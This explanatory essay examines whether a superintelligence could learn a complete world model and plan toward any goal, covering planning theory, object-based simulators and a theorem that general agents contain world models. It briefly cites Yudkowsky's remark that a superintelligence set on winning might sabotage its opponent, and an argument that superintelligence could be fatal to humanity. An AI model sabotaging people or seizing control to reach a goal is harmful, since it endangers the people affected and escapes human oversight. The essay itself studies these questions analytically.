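# Could a superintelligence model the world completely enough to reach any goal?

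## The claim, its parts and its versions

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually a machine, that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person in intellectual activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions are based on performance and leave open how such a mind would achieve it.

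In one picture, the superintelligence knows how every object in the world affects every other object, so it can work out a chain of actions that leads to whatever goal it has.

Most adults know thousands of links between actions and results, such as that pressing the switch on a kettle makes the water boil. Someone who wants tea chains a few of these together. She fills the kettle, presses the switch, waits, and pours the water over the leaves. A superintelligence is imagined to have this ordinary skill without its limits. It would know the links for everything there is and could chain together as many as its goal required.

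### The terms

A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict what follows from a given situation and action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) similarly says that world models describe how the world evolves and how actions influence future outcomes. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that living things carry "working models" of the world and try out actions on them before acting. Researchers now use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models.

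A state is a description of the situation at one moment, as detailed as the model requires. For the tea, it might include the water level, the temperature and whether the house has power, but not the colour of the kettle. An action is something the system can do that may change the state. The transition function gives, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. Pressing the switch leads to boiling water with a probability of perhaps 0.999 if the kettle has water and the house has power, but does nothing if the power is off.

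A complete model is a world model that gives correct probabilities for every state and every action. It can still leave outcomes uncertain. For example, if the state includes nothing about how a fair die is thrown, the correct model gives each face a probability of one in six, and no model can predict the roll better from that state.

An agent rarely sees the whole state, either. A dead kettle may mean a blown fuse or a power cut, and the person in the kitchen has to consider both until she checks the lights. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, formally describes an agent that gets partial observations, keeps a probability for each state that might be the true one, and updates those probabilities as more observations arrive.

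A goal is a condition on how the world goes, such as reaching a certain state or passing through several in order. Planning means using a world model to search for actions that make a goal likely. The planner applies the transition function to the present state and a candidate action, then applies it again to the predicted state and the next action, and so on. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes the result as a set of trajectories, each showing how the world might go under a different sequence of actions. The planner then picks the sequence most likely to achieve the goal.

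A plan that depends on a long chain of links can easily fail even when each link is fairly reliable. If a plan needs twenty links to hold and each holds nine times in ten, it succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9 to the twentieth power). Pierre-Simon Laplace made the same calculation in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902) for a story passed through twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, and put its credibility at less than one in eight. If each link instead holds 999 times in 1,000, the twenty-link plan succeeds 98% of the time. To carry out a long plan, a planner therefore needs either very reliable links or the chance to observe what happened and correct the next step.

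### Four premises

The picture combines four premises, and a person can accept some of them without the rest:

1. Objects and their interactions are enough to describe the world.
2. A system could learn all of those interactions.
3. The system could search what it has learned for a route to a goal.
4. Such a route exists for any goal.

In chess, the second can be true without the third. A beginner who has learned the rules knows what every move does to the board but still cannot find the winning moves.

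The fourth premise is false as it stands. A player who knows everything about tic-tac-toe still cannot force a win, because the opponent can always secure a draw by playing correctly. The AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in his 2016 encyclopedia entry *Superintelligent*, where he says that a superintelligence would play the game optimally and still not beat a human. He adds that if it strongly wanted to win, it might sabotage the opponent, so whether a goal is reachable depends on whether actions outside the game count. Some goals are unreachable whichever actions count, and a complete model would give every plan for reaching them zero probability of success. For example, no one can prevent rain that fell last night, or send a probe from Earth to Mars in one minute, when light takes at least three.

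The claim must therefore mean, more narrowly, that for any *reachable* goal, the system finds a way of acting that has the best achievable chance of success. Let π be a rule that fixes an action for every situation, and let P(g | s, π) be the probability that goal g comes about when the system starts in state s and follows π. The best achievable chance is the highest value of P(g | s, π) over all the rules available to the system. It is 0 for a win at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, 1/6 for a six on one throw of a fair die, and close to 1 for making tea in a working kitchen. A perfect model and a perfect search would let a system achieve this chance but not exceed it.

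The claim depends on how strictly one reads "any goal". A forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Goal completeness is like Turing completeness for AGI*, defines a goal-complete AI as one that takes an arbitrary goal as input and outputs actions that effectively steer the future toward it. The term is modelled on Turing completeness, the property that lets one computer run any program that another can run. A commenter objected that, if "arbitrary" is taken rigorously, most goals specify a position for every atom in the universe, and that a superintelligence does no better on average at such goals than a machine that acts at random. The author called this pedantic, because most possible outputs of a Turing machine are also enormous near-random strings that no computer on earth could produce, and people don't consider that a flaw in computers. He argued that what matters is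 being able to represent any goal in a large domain and, in a large fraction of cases, think of something useful to do about it.

That reply is sensible, but "a large fraction of cases" is weaker than "any". The same commenter pointed out that a machine trying random actions forever would also reach every goal eventually, so only the word "effectively" excludes such a machine from the definition. The author largely agreed with this point. An older and more careful definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, quoted in Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

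### Where the picture comes from

The claim in this form is a composite. Its parts come from different authors, several of whom describe a part only to reject it.

The oldest part of the claim comes from Laplace. In the same essay, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795, he imagines an intelligence that knows at one instant all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and is vast enough to analyse these data. For this intelligence, he writes, "nothing would be uncertain". In the terms above, the forces supply the transition function, the positions supply the state, and the analysis is the computation of later states. Since Laplace thought every event follows necessarily from the one before, all the probabilities in his version would be 0 or 1.

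Laplace's intelligence only watches, and the passage gives it no actions or goals. In his favourite example of successful prediction, Alexis Clairaut calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and predicted its return in 1759, but Clairaut had no way to change the comet's course. Laplace also didn't expect anyone to build such a mind. He thought human science tends toward it but will always remain "infinitely removed" from it. He introduced it to explain why people need probability, which on his account reflects partly what we know and partly what we don't.

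In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) write that if the world is as predictable as Laplace suggests, one should expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to exploit that regularity and excel in any domain. They dispute this view because chaos, the exponential growth of small errors, limits forecasts even for an unlimited mind. Even without chaos, as the comet example suggests, an agent could foresee an event perfectly and still be unable to change it.

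The forum post *Convergence Towards World-Models* comes nearest to stating the picture in full. It treats the world as a graph of nodes joined by arrows. Each node's value at each moment depends on the nodes whose arrows point to it. A system can read some of the nodes and set others. It also receives a score that depends on certain nodes, but it has no information about which ones. The system could be a neural network in training, an evolving species or a company in a market.

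If the score depends on a node right next to one the system can set, the system needs to model only the few other things that feed into that node. Adding a node in between delays the effect by a step and lets everything else that feeds into the intermediate node interfere. The farther off the target is, the more of the graph the system must take into account. Because the system initially has no information about what the score depends on, the best general policy is to learn every regularity it can: "build a complete world-model, then search it". The search looks for an answer to "how do I make X happen?", which is planning in the sense defined above.

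This argument shows that a system is pushed toward a complete model of its environment, but not that it ever reaches one. The model covers the whole environment only in the limit of infinite time, and the same post gives reasons to expect progress to stop well before then. A system may find a proxy for its real target that earns most of the available score, and habits built around the proxy can then block any improvement. A planner may search only one part of the model, as a chess player's planning does. If the world can be summarised well, a coarser model may be enough in place of the full graph. All this favours a model that is good in the parts of the environment that affect the system's rewards, which are much less than the whole.

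*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to pursue a general range of goals must have learned a world model. A model can be necessary for general competence without being complete.

### Three versions

It helps to separate three versions of the claim, because an objection that sinks one often leaves the others standing.

In the strong version of the claim, the system has a complete model of the world. Theorists of rational choice often use such agents as idealisations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it and can hold the entire game in his mind. An agent larger than its environment can model it exactly and think through the consequences of every possible course of action. If it is unsure which environment it faces, it can model all the candidates at once. The best-known mathematical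 version is Hutter's AIXI, which weighs every environment a computer program could generate and which no computer can run. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and is too small to hold an accurate, detailed model of it. Any machine that people build will be in Emmy's position, so the strong version is hard to take as a literal forecast.

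In the middle version, the model only has to be complete enough, meaning correct wherever a stated set of goals needs it to be. Making tea depends on the fuse but not on the path of each water molecule. Most current research on world models aims at something like this. The Shanghai team's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources, and aims to simulate actionable possibilities, not reproduce the world exhaustively. Emmy can do this too, using what Demski and Garrabrant call high-level models, which represent objects such as tables and chairs. But the middle version isn't a definite claim until someone states the goals. A model complete enough to run a warehouse may be useless for running an epidemic response. It is also hard to know in advance which details will matter, since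 few people think about the fuse until the kettle stops working.

The relative version requires only that the system predict and choose better than all humans, not that its model of the world be complete. Yudkowsky takes this view. His entry describes superintelligences as bounded, meaning that they are presumably not all-knowing, not infinitely fast, and not able to achieve every outcome someone can describe. He warns against taking comfort from these limits, since a supernova's heat is also bounded, but a flame-retardant suit would not protect someone from it.

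He divides the comparison with humans into two parts. One, epistemic efficiency, means having estimates that no human can predictably improve on, though they may be wrong. A superintelligence might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human could say that its estimate will probably be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light. It would already have allowed for that. Similarly, share prices are often wrong, but someone without private information can't tell whether they are too high or too low.

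A system is instrumentally efficient if no human can name actions that would serve its goal better than the ones it chooses. Suppose an observer predicts that such a system will follow plan π₀, then sees a plan π₁ that would, as far as anyone can tell, serve its goal better. The observer should drop the prediction, but shouldn't conclude that the system will follow π₁, because there may be an even better plan that the observer has missed. Neither kind of efficiency guarantees success. If the best achievable chance of success is 2%, an efficient agent fails 98 times in 100.

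The best-known argument that superintelligence would be fatal to humanity requires only this. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it toward some outcome. It acknowledges that no finite mind is perfectly efficient. Its example of steering is Stockfish, a chess program that brings the game to checkmate whatever a human opponent tries.

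A spectator at such a game cannot reliably predict Stockfish's next move, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can predict that it will win, and a draw or a loss would refute her prediction. She only needs to know the program's goal and that it is much stronger than its opponent. Similarly, someone who sets a thermostat to 20 °C can predict that the room will be at 20 °C tomorrow, but cannot list the times at which the heating will switch on. The thermostat keeps the room at that temperature without a model of the weather.

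A spectator can expect Stockfish to beat a human without being able to predict its moves. People reasoning about a superintelligence are in a similar position, so their failure to imagine how it would reach a goal is weak evidence that it couldn't. But the spectator's confidence rests on Stockfish's long record of games and on the fact that human opponents make mistakes it can exploit. A superintelligence does not yet exist, so it has no record, and someone still has to argue for each goal that there is a way to reach it.

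## How a system can model objects and their interactions and search for actions

The most direct way to store a transition function is a table with one row for every combination of state and action. Such a table could exist only for the smallest worlds. A workshop with 100 objects, each in one of ten conditions, has 10^100 joint states, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

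The same 100 objects form only 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2) and 161,700 triples (100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6). Each pair has 100 joint conditions, so a list of outcomes for all pairs has 495,000 entries. A similar list for triples has about 162 million, and a laptop can hold both. A usable model therefore stores short rules about a few objects at a time and computes the outcome of a particular joint state only when a planner needs it.

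### Rules in place of tables

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use an office robot that fetches coffee and mail to show how modeling each feature of the world separately reduces the number of probabilities needed. Six features describe the robot's world: its location and the tidiness of the lab, with five values each, and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is holding coffee. That makes 400 states, so a table for moving to the next room needs 400 × 400 = 160,000 probabilities. But when the robot moves, each feature's next value depends only on its own present value. Location and tidiness then need 25 probabilities each and the yes-or-no facts need four each, for a total of 66. The program multiplies six of these, one for each feature, to get the probability of a whole next state.

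If the robot also hands over its coffee whenever it reaches the office, the features affect each other, because whether it still holds coffee depends on where it is. The count rises to only 118. Researchers call such a model factored, and *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) credits the idea to a 1995 paper by Boutilier and others.

The rules are smaller than the table only because each feature depends on few others. If the next condition of every object in the workshop depended on the exact conditions of all 100 objects, each rule would need 10^100 rows and would be no better than the table.

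### Simulators built from objects

People wrote the office robot's rules by hand. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, had neural networks learn such rules from examples. Their simulator computes each moment from the one before:

1. Each object becomes a node, which holds numbers such as the object's position, velocity and mass.
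2. Each relation through which object i can affect object j becomes an edge from i to j, with attributes r such as the stiffness of a spring.
3. For each edge, a function f_R computes an effect: e_ij = f_R(o_i, o_j, r_ij).
4. For each object, the program adds up the effects that arrive along its edges.
5. Another function, f_O, computes the object's next state from its present state, that sum, and any outside influence x_j: o_j′ = f_O(o_j, x_j, Σ_i e_ij).
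6. The program feeds the new states back into step 3 to get the following moment.

An agent's action, such as a push on one object, can enter through x_j. The simulator applies the same f_R to every edge and the same f_O to every object, so it learns one rule for springs instead of one for each spring, and it can run on scenes with more or fewer objects than its training scenes.

For each kind of scene, Battaglia and colleagues trained their network on a million single steps from a physics engine. On six bodies attracting each other by gravity, the mean squared error of its predicted velocities was 0.25, compared with 82 for a baseline that kept each body's velocity constant and 76 for a version of the network without the edges. For balls bouncing in a box, the network's error was 0.0020 against the baseline's 0.074, and for a string falling onto a solid object it was 0.0011 against 0.018.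 When a network trained only on six bodies was tested on twelve, its error was 7.8, compared with 5.2 for a network trained on twelve and 166 for the baseline.

The test suited the method, though. The physics engine itself computed a force for each pair of bodies and added the forces up. The researchers also gave the network the exact state of every object and a list of the relations between them, both of which a machine in a real room has to work out from its sensors.

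In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the same edge-then-sum scheme to two real 3D-printed cubes on a table, one pushed into the other. They recorded three pushes and used them to tune the friction and contact settings of MuJoCo, a standard simulator with hand-written equations. The tuning cut MuJoCo's average error on 14 new pushes from 1.14 to 0.73, on a scale that combines errors in position and orientation. About two-thirds of the original error therefore remained, even with known laws and only two objects. They then trained their network on 3,000 pushes simulated in the tuned MuJoCo, and report that its accuracy on the real cubes is comparable to MuJoCo's, which is about as much as one could expect from a network trained on MuJoCo's output.

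A system that sees through a camera must first divide the picture into objects. Recent object-centred world models do this with slots, short lists of numbers that ideally each describe one object in view. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) uses four slots of 128 numbers each to describe a simulated robot's workspace. A model that instead divides the image into 196 patches uses about 75,000 numbers for the same picture. Slot-MPC learns to predict how the robot's actions will change the slots, and uses those predictions to plan.

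Over 50 attempts per task, the robot pressed a button 64% of the time, pulled a lever 52%, stacked blocks 42%, and put a square nut on a peg 22%. When the researchers replaced the slots with a single description of the whole scene, success barely fell on the two easier tasks, but it dropped to 20% for stacking and 4% for the nut. So dividing the scene into objects helped most on tasks where several things had to end up in the right places.

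The model predicted images fairly accurately. Its published signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a typical error per pixel of about 2% of the brightness range for the button and the blocks, and 5–6% for the lever and the nut. Yet the robot succeeded less often at stacking blocks than at pulling the lever. The tasks differ in difficulty, but accurate image predictions don't guarantee that a plan will work. A gripper that is a few millimetres off changes few pixels but can still miss the block.

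### Which edges to draw

If every object can affect every other, the number of edges grows with the square of the number of objects. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists this as a weakness of object-centred models, and another survey, *Graph World Models* (2026), finds that these models mainly handle small numbers of discrete things. The usual remedy is to leave out most edges. Huang and colleagues, for example, draw an edge between two surfaces only when they come within a set distance of each other. The simulator misses real contacts if that distance is too small and spends time checking pairs that never touch if it is too large.

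Linking objects by distance works for cubes, but a light switch affects a lamp across the room. The model in *World-as-Graph* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) redraws its edges at every time step, joining each slot to the slots whose learned descriptions are most similar to its own. Similarity is an imperfect proxy for influence, because a switch need not resemble its lamp. Yang and colleagues built the model because, they argue, earlier object-centred models may predict each object mostly from its own past motion. A model that does this can still score well when objects rarely collide. In the bouncing-ball scenes of Battaglia and colleagues, each ball was colliding in less than 1% of time steps.

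### Where the division into objects strains

Some effects occur only when several objects act together. Suppose a vault door opens only when two people turn their keys at the same moment. Neither key has any effect alone, so adding their separate effects would wrongly predict that the door stays shut. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) defines a higher-order interaction as a coupling among three or more elements that no sum of pairwise contributions can reproduce. Here the elements are the two keys and the door.

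An interaction network can handle the vault. Each key can send an effect of 1 to the door, and f_O can open the door when the sum reaches 2. As *When higher-order interactions matter* (2026) points out, a graph that links objects in pairs can still have rules that depend on more than two objects. But it adds that rewriting a group effect in terms of pairs sometimes only moves the complexity elsewhere. If the door had 20 keys and opened for an arbitrary set of combinations, f_O would have to distinguish about a million cases (2^20).

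Whether a group effect is present can depend on what the model includes. For example, several species that eat the same plant each interact with it in a pair. If an ecologist leaves the plant out, the remaining species appear to affect each other as a group. Conversely, Pérez-Reche shows that adding a variable can turn a group effect into pairs. Recording events at coarser time intervals can also make a series of separate meetings look like one group event. So an apparent group effect may mean that an object is missing from the model, and it can be hard to tell whether one is. According to *Higher-order interactions in ecology can be hidden in plain sight* (2026), records of how species' numbers change can conceal group effects, and testing every group soon requires an impractical number of experiments. A hundred species, for example, form 3.9 million groups of four.

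Objects also merge, split and change kind. When someone pours milk into tea, two liquids become one, and a model with a fixed number of slots must either leave a slot idle or describe the same liquid twice. *Learning Particle Dynamics Subject to Rigid Body Manipulations Using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simulator that treats a liquid as many particles and each solid object around it as a single body. To model melting ice, such a simulator would need a further rule for converting a solid body into particles.

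Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, tested planning on a task in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The agent succeeded more often when the slots separated the objects more cleanly. Its success rate was 84.7% with good slots and 74.7% with an encoder that split objects across slots and mixed them with the background. But when the researchers changed an object's shape, every model they tested failed, including those without slots, because a new shape touches and pushes things differently. The models had learned how that particular block moves when pushed, not a general rule for blocks.

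### The choice of scale

One way to avoid objects that merge is to describe everything as atoms, which keep their identity when milk meets tea. But a cup of tea contains about 8 × 10^24 water molecules. Coarser objects are fewer, but their rules are less regular. An economist might describe an industry as a few hundred firms, for example, but firms merge and go bankrupt, and what a firm does next depends on people inside it whom the model leaves out. The cells a biologist studies fall between atoms and firms in both number and regularity.

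Boutilier and colleagues describe the same trade-off for states: representing them in more detail often improves predictions but increases the computation needed to choose an action. A model can use several scales at once. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes simulators whose nodes are points on a mesh. The mesh can be made finer where the physics is most active, such as around a crease in a bending sheet.

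Whether the first premise holds, that objects and their interactions are enough to describe the world, depends on what counts as an object. Until someone specifies that, "how every object affects every other" has no definite meaning. For example, an economist may treat a firm as one object, while a physicist would treat it as a vast number of interactions. The premise may well hold at the scale of atoms, but no one could use it there. At the scales where planning is feasible, it holds only approximately, and how well depends on the goal.

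### How a planner finds actions

Suppose a small kitchen has three objects: a fuse, a kettle of water, and a cup with tea leaves in it. An agent can press the kettle's switch or pour the water into the cup. It wants tea within three actions. The fuse is intact or blown, the water is cold or hot, and the cup is waiting, full of tea, or spoiled. That makes 12 joint states, and full tables for both actions would need 288 probabilities. Four short rules do the same work:

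| Action | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Fuse intact, water cold | 0.7: water boils; 0.2: nothing happens; 0.1: fuse blows |
| Press | Anything else | Nothing happens |
| Pour | Water hot, cup waiting | 0.9: tea; 0.1: the water misses the cup, but enough is left for another try |
| Pour | Water cold, cup waiting | The leaves are spoiled |

At the start, the fuse is intact, the water is cold, and the cup holds no tea and isn't spoiled. Once the cup holds tea or is spoiled, neither action changes it.

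**Forward search** starts from the present state and predicts every possible result of every action, step by step, producing a tree of possible states. The planner then calculates values from the ends of the branches back to the present state. An action's value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and a state's value is that of its best action.

With one action left, the chance of tea is 0.9 if the water is hot and zero if it is cold. With two left, hot water gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, since the agent can pour again after a miss. Cold water with an intact fuse gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, since the agent can press and then pour. At the start, with three actions left, pouring would spoil the leaves, so the agent presses. Its chance of tea is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.819, the highest achievable.

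To reach it, the agent has to look at the kettle after each action. Of the eight sequences it could fix in advance, the best is press, press, pour. The water is hot after two presses with probability 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so this sequence gives tea with probability 0.84 × 0.9 = 0.756. Feedback, which means observing the result of one action before choosing the next, adds about six percentage points.

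**Backward search** starts from the goal and works back through the actions that could bring it about. Only pouring hot water makes tea, and only pressing the switch with an intact fuse makes the water hot. The fuse is intact now, so the search has found a route, which is to press the switch and then pour the water. It never considers routes that put cold water in the cup, because none leads to tea. Boutilier and colleagues report that planning researchers generally thought backward search more effective, because an agent can usually take many actions in a given situation but only a few of them lead to a given goal. They also cite work that favours forward search. A planner can run both searches until they meet.

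When the results of actions are certain, either search can stop at the first route to the goal. When they are uncertain, the planner generally has to build the whole tree to be sure of the best choice, and the tree grows quickly with the length of the plan.

**Planning a few steps, acting and replanning** keeps the tree small. The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. In the kitchen, a planner that looks two steps ahead makes the same choices as the full search, so it also gets tea with probability 0.819. A planner that looks only one step ahead may spoil the leaves, because no single action makes tea from cold water and so pressing and pouring score the same. The usual fix is to give the planner a rough estimate of each state's value, such as 0.9 for hot water.

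How far ahead the planner looks can also change which goal it pursues. Boutilier and colleagues give their robot a reward of 3 when no coffee request is outstanding and 1 when no mail is waiting, but each attempt to deliver coffee has only a 30% chance of success. With two actions left, the robot should fetch the mail, which it is sure to deliver. With three left, it has time for two attempts to deliver coffee, so it should fetch the coffee instead.

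Replanning also limits the damage from a faulty model. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds that in a simulator made of nodes and edges, an error in one step grows over later steps and spreads along the edges to other objects. If the model also predicts the edges, a misplaced object can get the wrong neighbours. When the system replans, it replaces the predicted state with a measured one, so errors have only a few steps to build up. Replanning doesn't help when the first action is irreversible, like pouring cold water on the leaves.

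### Planning and learned policies

An agent can also act without any visible search by following a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every situation. In the kitchen example, the policy "if the water is hot, pour; otherwise, press" is sufficient. An agent following it gets tea with probability 0.819, the same as with the full search, and the policy takes no time to compute. The next section covers whether such a policy can contain a hidden model.

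A planner can search once and record the result as a policy, or an agent can learn a policy by trial and error or by imitation. A planner has the advantage when something changes. If the goal is now iced tea, a planner can search the same rules for a new sequence of actions, provided the rules cover ice. The policy doesn't cover iced tea, so it needs new training.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes other weaknesses of policies learned by imitation. These policies need examples from a wide range of situations. A small mistake can put the agent in a situation no demonstrator encountered, where it is more likely to make another. Training also rewards agreement with the demonstrator, so it gives the agent no incentive to outperform the demonstrator.

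Many systems combine the two approaches. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent in which one policy chooses which objects should interact next and another produces the movements to make them interact. In Spieler and colleagues' system, a policy trained to imitate a few expert demonstrations proposes a sequence of actions, and the planner adjusts it to bring the predicted slots as close as possible to those in a picture of the goal. This takes about half a second per step on one graphics processor.

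In their results, the policy alone did as well as the full system on the button and the lever. Adding planning raised success from 36% to 42% on stacking and from 18% to 22% on the nut. They call this improvement notable, but with 50 attempts per task, the gains are only three and two extra successes, which could easily be chance. Without the policy's proposals, planning succeeded on 32% of button presses and 18% of lever pulls, and never on the two harder tasks. The model was the same with and without the proposals, so planning did worse because it lacked a good place to start searching.

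## How much an agent must know to reach many different goals

The kitchen policy "if the water is hot, pour; otherwise, press" makes tea as often as a full search, but it contains almost no information about the kettle. It is the best policy whether a press boils the water seven times in ten or one time in ten, so no one could work out the kettle's reliability by watching an agent follow it.

That changes when the agent has to handle many goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate transition function. They recover the model from the goals and the policy, whereas a planner uses a model and a goal to find a policy.

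### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a simplified world with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the whole state at every step and can get from any state to any other. It is also deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each a state or action that must come about immediately, at the next step, or eventually. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals the agent must reach in order. A goal can also include alternatives. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot must deal with a broken machine, either by repairing it through a fixed series of actions, each of which must have the right result, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

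The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, is how far its chance of reaching a goal may fall below the best achievable chance, as a fraction of that best chance. For every goal g of depth n or less, the theorem requires

P(g | s, π) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best achievable chance of g.

If the best achievable chance is 0.8 and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 0.6.

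The maintenance robot example shows why such an agent has to know probabilities. Suppose the robot has time either to attempt a five-step repair or to look for an engineer, whom it has a 70% chance of finding. It has to choose before it can see how the repair goes. If each repair step works 90% of the time, the whole repair succeeds 59% of the time, and the robot should look for the engineer. If each step works 95% of the time, the repair succeeds 77% of the time, and the robot should start repairing.

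### Recovering a probability from choices

The proof turns this kind of choice into a measuring instrument. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability P that pressing the kettle's switch boils the water, which is 0.7. In this kitchen, unlike the earlier one, the agent can cool the water and replace a blown fuse, so it can always try again. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

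- Raise the left arm, then press the switch 50 times and have the water boil *at most* k times.
- Raise the right arm, then press the switch 50 times and have the water boil *more than* k times.

The agent can't influence how often the water boils. It only chooses which arm to raise, and that choice commits it to one alternative. A perfect agent therefore raises the arm that matches the more likely result.

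If k is 20, the water will almost certainly boil more than 20 times, so the agent raises its right arm, but if k is 45, it raises its left. The observer repeats the offer for every k and looks for the k at which the agent switches arms. The chance of at most 34 boils is 0.43 and the chance of at most 35 is 0.55, so a perfect agent switches at k = 35. The observer divides 35 by 50 and gets 0.70.

An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. If its failure rate is 0.5, it can choose the less likely alternative only when that alternative is at least half as likely as the other, which happens only when k is 34 or 35. The agent must therefore first choose "at most k" when k is 34, 35 or 36, so the observer's estimate will be between 0.68 and 0.72.

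Fifty presses make a goal of depth 101. The agent has one opening action, and then two sub-goals per press: to get into position and press, and to get the required result. For a goal depth of n, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
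| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

The formula gives a worst-case bound on the error, which can be higher than the error could ever be. For the kettle with δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.09, though the true error can't exceed 0.02.

Greater depth makes up for a higher failure rate. According to the table, an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of reaching goals of depth 1,001 must know the probability as accurately as a perfect agent does at depth 101. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that often fails at very long tasks must have learned a highly accurate model.

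For the rare event in the last row, the possible error is more than four times the probability itself. When an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each try, a perfect agent offered 50 tries will always bet that it never happens. It would make the same bets if the chance were one in a hundred, or zero. The observer would need goals about 200,000 sub-goals deep to guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value. So an agent can be very good at goals of moderate depth without having learned how likely rare events are.

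The proof uses only a small family of bets to recover each transition probability, about as many bets as there are tries, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal. An agent that handles these bets well for every transition has, in principle, enough information to plan for any other goal in the same world. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how systems trained on one set of tasks come to perform others. The theorem shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

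### An experiment with a small world

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then offered the agents bets of various depths and compared the probabilities they recovered with the true ones. The average errors were:

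| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper bets reduced the error at first but made little difference beyond a depth of 100. The remaining error probably came mainly from inaccuracies in what the agents had learned. The world has 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps give about 100 tries of each. A probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, close to the remaining error.

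These agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because at every depth and amount of experience they failed completely at some goals. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since a real agent will probably also fail completely at a few goals.

But the researchers had built each agent to learn an explicit model from its experience and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices alone when the agent is known to have one. It doesn't show whether a system trained without an explicit model acquires one, which researchers study by testing the internals of trained networks.

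### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other method could give one. An agent that is perfect at every goal it must reach on the next step only has to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants, not how likely that result is.

If two switches each light a lamp with the same probability, they are equally good choices whether that probability is 0.9 or 0.1, so the choice reveals nothing about it. Richens and colleagues use a world like this, in which every action has the same effects, to show that no method could narrow down the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy.

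The robot needs a model because it has to combine steps. A ranking of single actions doesn't show whether five fairly reliable repair steps are more likely to succeed than one search for an engineer. To compare those plans, the robot needs each action's probability of success, or something equivalent.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and that it sees the whole state.

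An agent that flips a coin every time it has to raise an arm gets at least half the best achievable chance of success on average, even though its choices contain no information about the kettle. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The observer looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to raise its left arm than its right. The guarantee is also weaker. With P = 0.5 and 50 tries, the largest possible error for a perfect agent is 0.11, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem. At a failure rate of 0.4, it is 0.18 instead of 0.09.

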